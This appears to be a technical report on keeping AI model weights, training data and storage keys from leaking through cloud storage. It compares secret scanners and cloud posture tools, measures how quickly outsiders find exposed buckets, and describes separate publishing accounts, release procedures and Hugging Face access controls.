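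| GitHub | 1,721 | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% |
| Unnamed commercial scanner | 86,607 | 25% | 48% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | Under 1% | 67% |

No scanner did well at both finding secrets and avoiding false alerts. GitHub's scanner produced few alerts, most of them correct, but missed nearly two-thirds of the secrets. SpectralOps found many more but produced 1.5 million alerts. Running more than one scanner also makes sense, since TruffleHog found 334 secrets that neither Gitleaks nor SpectralOps reported.

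These results are from early 2023, and the scanners have changed since. Gitleaks and TruffleHog also had an advantage, because the people who built SecretBench used both to assemble it, as *AssetHarvester* (2024) points out. People labeled the secrets by reading the surrounding code, without testing whether they worked. A scanner that reports only working keys would therefore score badly on recall for omitting dead ones, even though a security team would prefer not to see them.

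*AssetHarvester* suggests that a scanner does better when it is designed for a specific kind of secret. The tool searches for database passwords and matches each to the server it opens, which helps a team judge what is at risk. It achieved 92% precision and 90% recall, while the nine general scanners stayed below 50% precision and 41% recall on the same kind of secret. Nobody seems to have measured a similar tool for storage keys.

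Small details of a scanner's pattern can greatly affect how many credentials it finds. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) placed credentials that a scanner should recognize in different contexts, such as a settings file or the middle of a line of code. The main scanner in the study, which Mishra wrote, found at least 99.8% of them in ten contexts, but 52% when the credential ended in a hyphen.

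The cause was \b, a common instruction that matches only at the edge of a word, meaning between a letter, digit or underscore and any other kind of character. There is no such edge between a hyphen and a quotation mark, so the match fails. Azure account keys end in "==", so a pattern for them that ends in \b would fail in the same way on nearly every key.

Mishra found a different fault in Gitleaks, which accepted a key only if one of a fixed list of characters came after it. When any other character followed, Gitleaks missed six of the nine credential types it could otherwise detect. TruffleHog did not have this fault but recognized the fewest types. Mishra's first fix for the hyphen problem looked sensible, but it made two rules fail completely on a case they had previously handled correctly, and only rerunning the whole test revealed this. A company that writes its own patterns for storage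 keys should rerun its full set of tests after every change.

Language models may find more secrets than conventional scanners because they can read the code around a string. In *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus found 166 of 194 secrets in the web code of 113 business applications. The best conventional scanner found 151, and eight others found fewer. A language model drafted the list of secrets before people added what it missed, so the comparison may favor models. Running a language model over petabytes of training data would also cost far more than pattern matching.

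### Storage keys in training data

Ayrey found 221,303 working credentials in 7.6 petabytes of public Hugging Face datasets, many of which open cloud storage. They included 8,557 Google Cloud service account keys across 3,811 projects, and 3,343 AWS keys. Of the AWS keys, 907 could list the buckets in their accounts, for a total of 8,676 buckets.

The buckets held at least 185 terabytes. Much of that could have been harmless, since companies also keep public files on S3, so Ayrey's team checked the bucket settings in the largest accounts. It confirmed that 51.7 terabytes were in buckets whose owners had turned on every public access block setting, even though working keys to those buckets were in a public dataset. The true figure could be higher, because the team checked only the largest accounts. Some of the bucket names contained words like "backup", "customer" and "invoice".

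The team read only the buckets' sizes and settings, and never opened the files or listed their names. This was the right way to treat other people's data. It showed that the keys gave access to that information, but not that every key allowed downloads, so the amount a stranger could have copied is somewhat uncertain.

The study by Truffle Security, which sells a scanner, is dated 1 June 2026 but mentions news about OpenAI and Hugging Face involving stolen keys. That can only be the break-in that Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described in July. The scan began before that news, but the company must have published or revised the page afterwards.

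Keys often leak long before anyone builds a dataset. Many datasets copy public code, so a key committed to GitHub years ago ends up in every dataset that includes the repository. Web pages also contain leaked keys. Truffle Security's *Research finds 12,000 live API keys and passwords in DeepSeek's training data* reported on the secrets in Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that developers use for training.

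Keys can also leak through chatbots. Someone at a Brazilian lending company pasted code containing an AWS key into a chatbot, and the conversation became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of chats. Ayrey found about 18 copies of that dataset's text with the key still in it. Scanning the company's own repositories would not have found any of them.

### Leaks at AI companies

Wiz searched for secrets from the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies, and found verified leaks at 65% of them. Wiz's *Exposure Report* describes a search that went well beyond the companies' official repositories to cover old versions of files, deleted copies of projects, the logs of automated jobs and employees' personal repositories. One company with leaked secrets had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub.

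Some of the leaks were serious. A Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of a project gave access to about 1,000 private models. Keys for Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs, exposed the training data of many of the same company's private models. Wiz, which sells security software, found at least one verified leak at 65% of companies. It gave no total for the secrets it found, so the figure could reflect anything from a few stray keys to a serious problem at each company. Nearly half of Wiz's warnings failed to reach the affected company or got no reply.

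xAI had a similar leak in 2025. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that an employee had posted a key on GitHub that for two months let anyone use private language models, some apparently built for work with internal data from SpaceX, Tesla and X. The key gave access to the models' answers, which is less than a copy of the weights, but the answers could still have revealed internal information.

A broader study, *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026), examined 972,546 public applications on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, AI platforms that let developers run models for other people. It detected 3,418 different tokens in the code and packaged software of 4,846 applications, about 0.5% of the total.

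Hugging Face already scans its repositories with TruffleHog, as Truffle Security's *TruffleHog Partners with Hugging Face to Scan for Secrets* explains. Gu and colleagues take the leaked tokens that remain as evidence of large gaps in detection. They are likely right in part, but a token can also remain because its owner ignored a warning.

### Notebooks, checkpoints and old versions

AI researchers keep much of their work in files that code scanners handle poorly. A notebook, for example, stores code together with its output. If a researcher prints a signed link and later deletes the line that printed it, the link can stay in the saved output. Scanners can read notebooks as text, but one that skips long outputs to save time would miss the link. Skipping whole file types is also known to cause misses. Basak and colleagues found that GitGuardian's scanner ignored web pages to avoid false alarms,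 although web pages were among the five file types with the most secrets in SecretBench.

Datasets and checkpoints need more preparation before scanning. Many datasets are compressed, so the scanner has to unpack them before it can find a key. A checkpoint, a saved copy of a model during training, can include the training program's settings as well as the weights, and those settings may contain the address and key of the storage the program read from. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues searched more than 80 million files for *Hey, Your Secrets Leaked!* and found keys inside AI models as well as ordinary software, according to Gu and colleagues. Unpacking every checkpoint takes time when each is hundreds of gigabytes, but a scanner can read the settings and skip the weights, which are only numbers.

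Developers often build a container image, a bundle of a program and everything it needs to run, on top of someone else's, so a key left in one image can end up in others. Gu and colleagues found a token for the Replicate team's own Hugging Face account in the image of an official Replicate application. The same token was also in the images of 76 other applications.

Deleting a secret from the current version of a file doesn't remove it from the file's history. Anyone who downloads the repository can go back to the earlier version, and copies of the project may keep the secret even after the owner rewrites the history. Truffle Security's count of 543,699 credentials leaves out these deleted secrets because its snapshot contained only the latest version of each project's main branch. A company should scan the full history before it makes a repository public, and it should revoke any key it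 finds instead of just deleting it.

Logs can expose secrets that developers have stored correctly. Hugging Face lets developers store a key in a protected setting, outside the code, but a program that prints the key puts it in the log. Gu and colleagues found that strangers could read those logs. They flagged 936 applications for possible leaks of this kind, checked 500 of them and confirmed leaks in 94, a precision of 18.8%. At that rate, about 176 of the 936 would have real leaks. The false alarms included programs that printed only the first few characters of a key.

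Gu and colleagues recommend that platforms replace secret values with placeholders in their logs. This works for keys stored in the protected settings, because the platform has those values and can match them in the logs. It wouldn't hide a SAS token that a researcher had pasted into the code.

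## Automated checks of cloud settings

A storage bucket can be open to everyone without a key or link appearing in any file, so a secret scanner, which searches text for keys and links, can miss it. To find that mistake, a company has to check the bucket's settings. Posture management software does this repeatedly for every cloud account it can log in to. It usually finds a mistake only after someone has made it, so its value depends on how long the data stays exposed before somebody acts.

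### From settings to alerts

The software repeatedly fetches a list of each account's resources, such as buckets, databases and rented machines, from the cloud provider. It then reads their settings and compares them with a set of rules, for example that every bucket must have a public access block.

Better tools for checking cloud settings combine related problems to work out who can reach the data and what they could do with it, then rank the result. For example, a bucket of model checkpoints might have a policy that lets anyone read it, have its public access block turned off, and keep no earlier versions of overwritten files. A simple tool would report these as three separate problems in a long list. Security Hub, AWS's posture management service, combines several traits of a bucket into one exposure finding with a severity level, and AWS notes that fixing a single trait can lower the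 severity. Google simulates the paths an attacker could take and uses the results to score many of its findings. The software then alerts someone or repairs the setting, and repeats the checks.

People usually write the rules for these checks, so a new kind of mistake goes unreported until someone writes a rule for it. *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (2026) proposes removing this manual step between the disclosure of a weakness and protection against it.

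The rules also cover only the settings that the software reads. According to Google Cloud, its Security Health Analytics service checks buckets but not the individual files in them. It would presumably miss a single file made public in an otherwise private bucket. It does check whether a bucket uses uniform bucket-level access, which prevents files from having their own permissions.

### Scheduled scans and checks after a change

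Some checks run on a schedule, and others run when someone changes a setting. The delays in the table come from the providers' documentation, including AWS's *Schedule for running security checks*.

| Check | When it runs |
|---|---|
| AWS Security Hub, scheduled | Every 12 or 24 hours, depending on the rule |
| AWS Security Hub, after a change | When AWS records the change, which can take up to 24 hours if the customer has chosen daily recording |
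| AWS IAM Access Analyzer | Within about 30 minutes of a change to a policy |
| Google Security Health Analytics, scheduled | Every day, or every 48 hours in the cheaper tiers |
| Google Security Health Analytics, after a change | Within several minutes |

Google no longer offers Security Health Analytics to new customers and directs them to Compliance Manager instead. Azure has an alert that warns a company when someone opens a container of sensitive data to unauthenticated readers, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Defender for Cloud recommendations, alerts, and incidents*.

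A scheduled scan can miss a short exposure. If a researcher makes a bucket public at 10:00 to send a colleague some files and closes it at 16:00, a scan at midnight finds nothing wrong. A reopened bucket can also go unnoticed. If an employee closes a bucket and marks the finding as resolved, but someone reopens the bucket before the next scheduled check, Security Hub leaves the finding marked as resolved.

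Checks triggered by a change avoid most of these problems, but they depend on the provider detecting the change. AWS Config, which records changes for Security Hub, charges for recording, and AWS advises customers on how to save money by recording less. A company whose researchers create and delete resources all day has a good reason to choose daily recording, which makes these checks about as slow as a scheduled scan.

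Google's posture management service can also check AWS and Azure, but only on a schedule. A company that uses it to watch several clouds may therefore get warnings within minutes for its Google buckets and a day later for the others.

### How IAM Access Analyzer summarizes a policy

Most companies that sell posture management don't publish how their software decides who can reach a bucket. AWS has published the method for IAM Access Analyzer, which it launched in December 2019. (IAM is Identity and Access Management, AWS's permissions system.) Access Analyzer lists who has access to a bucket and leaves the customer to judge whether they should, whereas Block Public Access checks only whether the bucket is public.

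Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, explain the method with a policy that has three statements:

- allow any request from network A or network B
- allow any request from a member of organization 2
- deny any request from network B unless it comes from a member of organization 1

The last statement cancels parts of the other two, so it takes some thought to see who has access. One way to find out is to list every combination of the values the policy names, counting "any other" as a value, and have Zelkova, AWS's policy-checking tool, test each one.

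| | Organization 1 | Organization 2 | Any other organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Network B | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| Any other network | Denied | Allowed | Denied |

This gives the right answer, but it takes nine tests and produces five separate results. The number of combinations also grows quickly. A policy that names nine values in each of four fields has 10,000 combinations, because each field can also hold a value the policy doesn't name.

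Access Analyzer instead starts with the broadest possible description and narrows it only where necessary. For each description, it uses Zelkova to check whether the policy allows any request that fits the description but none of its more specific versions. If so, it keeps the description as a finding. Otherwise, it splits the description into those versions and tests each one.

1. It begins with "any network, any organization". The policy allows nothing from an unnamed network and an unnamed organization, so the software splits this description into four: network A, network B, organization 1 and organization 2.
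2. Network A lets in members of unnamed organizations, so "network A" becomes a finding. Organization 2 can connect from unnamed networks, so "organization 2" becomes another. The software has to split the other two descriptions.
3. The only combination left that the findings don't already cover is network B with organization 1. The policy allows it, so it becomes the last finding.

After six tests, the software reports three findings about who the policy lets in: anyone on network A, anyone in organization 2, and members of organization 1 on network B. If the policy had allowed public access, the software would have stopped after one test and reported a single finding covering everyone.

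Backes and colleagues prove that the findings cover every request the policy allows. An administrator who considers each finding safe can therefore conclude that the whole policy is safe, without working out how its statements interact. The findings can be slightly too broad, though. For example, "Organization 2" includes requests from network B, which the policy denies. Such errors may prompt an unnecessary review, but that is better than overlooking an outsider's access.

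Backes and colleagues randomly selected 1,387 policies in real use and tested the software on the 165 that had at least ten possible findings. These policies were 56 to 810 lines long. The software took less than 430 milliseconds per finding on all but one policy, which took 2,267 milliseconds. On 64% of the policies, the software's list of findings was at most a fifth as long as the full list of possible findings. These are AWS's own figures, and they don't measure whether people who read the summaries notice more mistakes.

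The calculation therefore doesn't cause the customer's wait of up to half an hour. AWS adds that Access Analyzer occasionally gets no notice of a change, in which case it analyzes the policy in its next regular scan, within 24 hours. According to AWS's *Reviewing bucket access using IAM Access Analyzer for S3*, findings can also take up to six hours to appear after someone changes an account's public access block. This delay is risky because lifting the block can make old buckets public again, including ones forgotten for years.

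### The zone of trust

The company chooses a zone of trust, either one account or the whole organization, and Access Analyzer reports access from outside it. This can catch a mistake that Block Public Access lets through, such as a policy with a mistyped account number. Someone at the company then has to recognize that the number is wrong. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that the tool can't determine who owns the other account.

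The tool analyzes policies rather than access logs, so a finding means that an outsider could gain access, not that anyone has. It also reports a finding when it can't determine whether a statement gives an outsider access.

A company also has to turn on the external access analyzer in every AWS region where it has buckets. If a team moves its training data to a new region to use cheaper processors, the analyzers in the old regions won't check the new bucket.

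According to AWS, users can also see the findings for a bucket policy before they save it. This makes the tool a preventive control, because a researcher who notices a mistake at this point can fix it before any data is exposed. But the researcher has to read and understand the preview, and someone in a hurry to share a file may not.

### The exposure window

The exposure window has three parts:

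exposure window = time to detection + time to triage + time to repair

This example assumes that triage (deciding whether an alert is real and who should deal with it) takes four hours and the repair takes one. With a daily scan, a mistake made at a random time waits 12 hours on average for the next scan.

| Method | Detection | Triage | Repair | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily scan, average | 12 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour | 17 hours |
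| Daily scan, worst case | 24 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour | 29 hours |
| Check after a change | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 1 hour | 5.5 hours |
| Check after a change, automatic repair | 30 minutes | None | A few minutes | Just over 30 minutes |

Faster detection helps a lot here, but only because someone deals with the alert the same day. Suppose a researcher makes a bucket public at 18:00 on Friday and the security team next looks at its alerts at 9:00 on Monday. A check after the change would send an alert at 18:30, and a nightly scan would send one at midnight. Either way, the team makes the bucket private again at 14:00 on Monday, after 68 hours of exposure.

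Triage is often the slowest part. *JAF* (2026), which tests AI agents on this work, describes the triage of cloud misconfigurations as a security problem in its own right. Microsoft lost the alert about its AI researchers' link at this stage.

### How soon outsiders arrive

Whether 5.5 hours is fast enough depends on how quickly strangers find the data. S3 has no public list of bucket names, so they have to guess a name exactly (APNIC, *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild*, 2024). Researchers have measured how long this takes by setting up decoys. Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues left 112 public buckets on S3 for six months (*Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild*, 2023). Cable, Gregory and colleagues had earlier set up 35 (*Stratosphere*, 2021). Orca Security put keys inside decoy buckets and also posted keys on GitHub (*2023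 Honeypotting in the Cloud Report*, 2023). Orca sells cloud security software, but the SANS Internet Storm Center also posted AWS keys on GitHub and got a similar result.

| Exposure | What happened | Time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key on GitHub | First use | 2 minutes | Orca Security |
| Key on GitHub | First tests of the key | Within minutes | SANS Internet Storm Center |
| Public bucket | First listing of the files | 40 minutes | Izhikevich and colleagues |
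| Public bucket | First access | 1 hour | Orca Security |
| Key in a public bucket | First use | Within 8 hours | Orca Security |
| Public bucket | First visit | Within 24 hours | Cable and colleagues |
| Public bucket | First download | 27 days | Izhikevich and colleagues |

For an ordinary bucket, either a daily scan or a check after each change would probably have closed the exposure before anyone downloaded a file. Among the 112 buckets, the fastest first download came after 27 days, and the average was 78 days. A key inside a bucket is more urgent. Orca's eight hours is longer than the 5.5-hour window of a check after a change, but shorter than the 17-hour window of a daily scan. Both checks are far too slow for a key on GitHub, which posture management doesn't search.

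These measurements are several years old, and attackers now use AI. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* describes an attack that the security company Sysdig observed in November 2025. The intruder found credentials in a public S3 bucket and had full control of the victim's cloud environment eight minutes later.

A bucket's name greatly affects how many visitors it attracts. Over the six months, buckets named after companies had visits from an average of 195 internet addresses. Buckets with random names that the researchers kept secret had visits from about one, and nobody downloaded anything from them. In a later experiment with buckets named after large companies, those in the technology sector attracted the most visitors. An AI developer that puts its own name and the word "production" in a bucket's name makes the bucket easy to find. Random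 names are an easy extra protection, though Cable and colleagues warn against relying on them.

Izhikevich and colleagues left a document containing a server password in the later buckets, and eight visitors downloaded it and tried to log in to the server.

Even a brief exposure can be long enough for someone to copy a model. At 100 megabytes a second, a stranger who started immediately could download about 2 terabytes in 5.5 hours. That is roughly the size of a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each.

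A company can't count on its cloud provider to notice first. AWS took four months to warn Cable and colleagues about their buckets. It warned Izhikevich and colleagues after nine days, but the warning covered only two of their 120 buckets.

### Exposures that the checks miss

Posture management tools can list the storage accounts that still accept account keys, but not the signed links that people made offline. They also miss any cloud account that nobody has connected to them.

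Access Analyzer also doesn't report access by AWS's own services. It would presumably miss a bucket that an engineer had mistakenly connected to the CloudFront network, because the bucket's policy gives access only to an AWS service.

The most common difficulty is that software can't tell whether a bucket is meant to be public. Cable and colleagues found 173,000 buckets whose files anyone could list, and many of them probably held websites or datasets that their owners wanted to share. They judged from file names that 10.6% of the public buckets contained sensitive data. An alert for every public bucket would report the settings correctly but waste the reviewer's time in most cases.

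When AWS's Access Analyzer flags a bucket that the company means to be public, a reviewer can archive the finding to record that intent. This keeps the list of alerts short, but the record covers only the bucket's permissions. If someone later copies private checkpoints into the bucket, the permissions stay the same, so Access Analyzer would not create a new finding.

Some tools also inspect the contents of storage buckets. Amazon Macie, for example, uses machine learning to look for sensitive information. This works for data with recognizable patterns, such as passport numbers and customer records. An unreleased model's weights look much like a published one's, so a company would probably have to label its weights for a tool to recognize them.

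### Automatic repair

Automatic repair removes the wait for triage, but it can break things. *Automated Cloud Remediation* (Perez, 2024) describes a company whose software removed a firewall rule that let in traffic from the whole internet. CloudFormation, the AWS service that had set up the system from a template, detected the missing rule and restored it. The two programs undid each other's work for a weekend before anyone noticed. The lasting fix in such a case is to correct the template. Perez works for a company that sells help with such repairs and argues for keeping people in charge of them, so the example isn't neutral, but the problem is plausible.

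Closing a public bucket also stops any training job that reads its data through the public permission, and the rented processors may sit idle until someone finds the cause. Software that repairs every violation immediately leaves no time to check for such jobs first.

The risk of automatically removing public access depends mostly on how long that access has existed. If a researcher opened a bucket half an hour ago, little can depend on the change yet, and undoing it restores settings that worked that morning. But many programs may rely on a bucket that has been public for three years. Except for buckets it has approved as public, a company could reasonably reverse new exposures automatically and send old ones to a person.

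Turning on a bucket's public access block is also safer than deleting its policy, because an engineer can quickly turn the block off if something breaks. Someone should still remove the public permission afterwards. AWS has published a workflow for finding, repairing and monitoring buckets with excessive permissions, but leaves the details to each customer.

### Evidence that the checks help

Nobody seems to have published an independent comparison of storage exposures at companies with and without posture management. The closest evidence comes from Cable and colleagues, who used the dates on AWS buckets to estimate how the share with dangerous permissions had changed over time. The share dipped in 2017 and 2018, around the time AWS launched Macie and published a series of articles on S3 security. Within a year it was rising again. Other things changed over the same period, so the dip may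 have had little to do with Macie.

The researchers also looked at buckets where strangers had left a file warning the owner that anyone could write to the bucket. Buckets with a warning from 2020 were 1.3 times as likely as similar ones without a warning to become private or disappear within a month. Those with older warnings were less likely to, presumably because the owners who pay attention had already acted. Alerts from software inside the company should work better than a stranger's file, but they also work only if someone reads them.

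Similar tools have had discouraging results in other settings. *Inside Job* (2025) compared security tools on network mistakes in Kubernetes, a system for running applications on clusters of machines. Platforms that monitor a system continuously could in principle have found most of the mistakes, but the study judged their effectiveness poor in practice. Only the study's own tool found every mistake in the test cases, which were chosen to cover the mistakes the study had identified. *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing* (2026) also reports wide differences between Kubernetes tools, with language models detecting more mistakes than tools based on fixed rules.

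There is better evidence for checking a change before it takes effect. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares the requests a web application would accept before and after a change. The tool found 168 new vulnerabilities in 72 published configurations, and maintainers have confirmed 54 of them. In one case, an administrator had blocked access to database files ending in ".sql" but left a compressed copy ending in ".sql.gz" open to everyone. Xiang and colleagues point out that administrators change permissions when someone can't get in, while excessive access often goes unnoticed for a long time. The same is likely true of buckets, since outsiders who can read one have no reason to report it.

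The only figures on AI storage come from companies that sell security products. AWSInsider's *Cloud AI Risk Report Highlights Amazon SageMaker Root Access Exposures* (2025) cites data from Tenable, which sells posture management, on training buckets for Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using and customizing AI models. Among organizations with such buckets, 14.3% had at least one without Block Public Access. Tenable's *Research Reveals Popular AI Tools Used in Cloud Environments are Highly Vulnerable* adds that 5% had at least one overly permissive bucket. The 5% figure is closer to a measure of exposure, because a bucket without its own block can still have a private policy or be covered by an account-wide block.

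More recent surveys cover AI storage less. The headline findings of Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) concern other problems; for example, 18% of organizations give AI services excessive permissions. The Cloud Security Alliance published an analysis by the security company Intruder, which studied 3,000 organizations of all kinds over the year to July 2026. A missing Block Public Access setting was the sixth most common problem Intruder found in AWS accounts.

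Tenable's scans from October 2024 to March 2025 found sensitive data in nearly one in ten public buckets, according to CIO Dive. Cable and colleagues reported a similar share, 10.6%, in 2021. The studies used different methods and samples, so the match may be a coincidence, but there is no sign in these figures that public buckets became safer over that period.

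## Separate accounts for data and models meant to be public

AI developers release datasets and models on purpose, so a company that bans all public storage will soon have to make exceptions. If it exempts one bucket at a time, public buckets end up scattered among private ones, and it becomes hard to tell which ones somebody opened by mistake. Instead, the company can exempt one publishing account, which holds only released files, and keep the public access block on every other account.

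Suppose a company has 60 public buckets spread over 400 cloud accounts. Someone who knows the projects has to judge whether each bucket should be public. If the company moves all 60 into one publishing account, any public bucket that later appears elsewhere is a mistake, and software can close it without human review.

Separate accounts also limit the damage from a carelessly created link. Wiz recommends dedicated storage accounts for external sharing and wrote that one could have limited Microsoft's 38-terabyte exposure. The reasoning is sound, but it concerns one case, and nobody seems to have measured how often companies with separate accounts for public files still expose private ones.

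The terms of AWS's Open Data Sponsorship Program, which hosts public datasets, also require each participant to create a new account and use it only for the program. AWS supplies a template that sets up a bucket with public read-only access and logging. The new account joins a billing organization run by AWS, so the developer's own organization policies presumably don't apply to it.

### Exempting an account on AWS

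A company can exempt whole accounts, but not individual buckets, from AWS's organization-level policy for blocking public access. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 policy syntax and examples*, the policy accepts only two values, "all" and "none", and has no field for a bucket's name or tag.

AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon S3 policies* suggests either exempting accounts that need public buckets from the enforced block on public access or moving those buckets into dedicated accounts. Dedicated accounts are safer because an exemption covers the whole account. If a company exempts a research account because it hosts one old website, every other bucket in that account loses the enforced block too.

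An older AWS control has the same limit. In the AWS support forum question *Require an Amazon S3 bucket to have block public access settings configured*, a customer asked how to exempt some buckets, and the accepted answer was to put whole accounts in an "exceptions" unit.

A company can attach the policy to the organizational units that hold research accounts and not to the publishing unit, but then someone has to remember to attach it to each new unit. Setting "all" for the whole organization and "none" for the publishing unit should be safer, because new units then start out blocked. After any change, AWS advises checking which policy is in effect on a few representative accounts.

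Buckets in the exempted publishing account can still be private. The release team can turn off the bucket-level block for the bucket that serves the public and leave it on for the one that stores access logs. The company should also start with a new account, because exempting an old one could put forgotten public permissions back into effect.

### Whether tags allow finer exceptions

On Google Cloud, a company can turn the rule off for its publishing project. Alternatively, an administrator can write one rule for the whole organization with an exception for a tag:

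- if the project has the tag "public-release: approved", don't enforce the block
- otherwise, enforce it

The tag keeps the exception in one central rule, so an administrator doesn't have to search every project for a local override. The company has to restrict who can attach the tag, as with AWS's exemption tags.

Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether the tag also works on a single bucket. Google Cloud's page on storage rules says that organization policies can depend on a bucket's tags. However, *Scope organization policies with tags* says that only seven "legacy managed" rules support tags on individual resources. Public access prevention is not among the seven, and *Organization policy constraints* lists it as a legacy rule. The page on tags is more specific and probably right, which would mean that Google's built-in rule allows exceptions by project but not by bucket.

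A company can still control individual buckets by writing its own rule. According to Google Cloud's *Manage Cloud Storage resources using custom constraints*, such a rule can check a bucket's public access setting and can depend on tags. In a publishing project, the rule could require every bucket without the release tag to block public access. It wouldn't affect existing buckets until someone updated them, which is another reason to start with a new project.

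Even with AWS's newer support for bucket tags, a tag can't exempt a bucket from Block Public Access. AWS's *Introducing attribute-based access control for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets* describes using tags to grant or deny access in other kinds of policy. The nearest equivalent to a tag exemption is a resource control policy that denies outsiders access to every bucket except those tagged for release. Wiz's *How to use AWS Resource Control Policies* explains that a policy denying outsiders access keeps a bucket closed to them even if an employee writes a bucket policy that would otherwise make it public.

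Tagging the public buckets is safer than tagging the private ones. Securosis, a security research firm, gives the example of a rule that lets only the organization's members access buckets tagged "classification: sensitive". That rule doesn't protect a bucket if an employee forgets the tag, and it may not protect a tagged bucket if nobody has turned on S3's tag checks for it. A rule that blocks outsiders unless the bucket has a release tag should keep the bucket closed to them in both cases.

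Bucket tags therefore bring AWS closer to allowing exceptions for single buckets, but they don't replace a publishing account. To use tags instead of a separate account, a company would have to lift Block Public Access from an account that also holds private data, and then rely on the tag rule alone. The rule is more useful as a second layer of protection in research accounts. If it allows access only to the company and named partners, it also blocks access granted to a mistyped account number, which Block Public Access doesn't.

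### One release, step by step

Here is how a release could work for an invented model with 7 billion parameters. The team's working folder contains more than the public should get:

| Contents of the working folder | Size | Release? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 14 GB | Yes |
| Model settings and vocabulary | 5 MB | Yes |
| License and instructions | 40 KB | Yes |
| Optimizer state, used to resume training | 56 GB | No |
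| Training settings, including a storage key | 12 KB | No |
| Weights of a larger, unreleased model | 140 GB | No |

The team lists each file with its size and SHA-256 hash, and someone outside the team approves the list. The list has to name individual files, because "everything in the folder" or "all weight files" would include the larger model. If a file changes after the approval, for example because a researcher overwrites the weights, its hash no longer matches and the release stops.

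A program copies the listed files to a private staging bucket. The bucket should be in an account that still blocks public access, because nobody has checked the copies yet. Linking to the working folder instead would expose the unreleased files, although it would save time.

A secret scanner searches the staged copies, including the contents of archives and checkpoints. Scanning the originals would be less reliable because researchers may still be changing them. If the team listed the training settings by mistake, the scan is the last good chance to find the storage key they contain. The program also checks that the bucket contains exactly the files on the list.

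**The release program uses a separate role that no researcher holds.** The role can read the staging bucket and add files to the public one, but it has no access to research storage, so the program can't fetch the larger model if given a wrong file path. Each version gets a new folder, and the program refuses any file name already in use, since S3 would otherwise replace the old file.

The public bucket's policy lets anyone read files but prevents anyone outside the company from writing or deleting them. The team also has to decide whether the public can list the files. Listing helps people download a dataset with thousands of parts, but it also shows them any file put there by accident.

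To check what the public can access, someone uses a computer outside the company's network, with no company login, to download each file and compare its hash with the approved list. They then try to upload a file, delete one and open a file in the working folder. All three attempts should fail. An employee's usual computer is a poor choice because its login or network may have access that the public doesn't.

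At 100 megabytes a second, each copy of this model takes under three minutes. The approval will usually take much longer.

### Why strangers must not be able to write

An attacker with write access to a public store can endanger everyone who downloads from it. Microsoft's exposed models were in the pickle format, which saves a Python object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions run when the user opens the file, and they can call functions that the file names, including one that runs a command on the user's computer.

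An attacker with write access could download a model, add an instruction that installs a program, and upload the result under the same name. The model could still work normally, so users would have little reason to be suspicious. The attacker's program would run with the permissions of whoever loaded the model, which at an AI company may include access to training data and storage keys.

AWS warns that files copied from public buckets could bring malicious components into a company's network, and Wiz advises security teams to check models from external sources for the same reason. The publisher's own staff are also at risk if they download the public copy, so the publisher's training jobs should load models from private storage.

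Safetensors, a widely used alternative to pickle, stores the weights as plain numbers with a short description of their layout, so loading a file doesn't run code from it. Someone with write access can still substitute a different model or change any Python code released alongside the weights. Users can detect a substitution by comparing hashes, but the company must publish the hashes outside the model's bucket, because an attacker who can replace the model could also replace hashes stored with it.

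### Model hubs as publishing accounts

Many developers publish through a model hub instead of their own cloud storage. NVIDIA, for example, calls its Hugging Face page its home for open model weights, datasets and demos. The page belongs to a Hugging Face organization, a shared account for a company's staff that is separate from the company's AWS or Google Cloud organization. The cloud providers' public access blocks don't cover the Hugging Face account, so the company has to rely on the hub's controls.

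Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* describes three settings for new repositories:

- **Public by default.**
- **Private by default.** Existing repositories keep their current visibility.
- **Private only.** Only the organization's administrators can change a repository's visibility.

The available controls depend on which plan the company pays for, as Hugging Face's *Team & Enterprise plans* shows. The free plan includes none of the controls in the table.

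| Control | Team | Enterprise | Enterprise Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make new repositories private by default | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disable public repositories in the organization | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revoke a member's token | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disable public repositories on members' personal accounts | No | No | Yes |
| Stop members from joining other organizations | No | No | Yes |
| Price per user per month | $20 | From $50 | Custom |

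Personal accounts are the largest gap on the cheaper plans. A researcher with a copy of the weights can publish them from a personal account, regardless of the restrictions on the company's organization. Even Enterprise Plus presumably can't control an account opened with a private email address.

A company can have two Hugging Face organizations, one for internal work, where public repositories are disabled, and one for releases, which has very few members. To release a model, the team copies the approved files into a new repository in the release organization. Making the working repository public would be quicker, but it would also publish earlier versions, including files the team had deleted.

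Within an organization, administrators can group repositories and give each member a role in the group. Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups* describes four roles. Members with the read role can't change anything. Contributors can create repositories and change only the ones they created. Members with the write role can change or delete any repository in the group, and the group's administrators can also manage its members.

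The auto-join option automatically adds the organization's members to a group. If an administrator sets it to assign the write role, every member can immediately replace the released models. Staff who only need to download public models don't need a role.

Access tokens need limits as well, because a program with a member's token can publish or overwrite files. According to Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*, an organization accepts all its members' tokens by default, including those with broad read or write access. It can instead accept only fine-grained tokens, which carry specific permissions, or require an administrator to approve each one. Administrators' tokens don't need approval, so a release organization should have few administrators.

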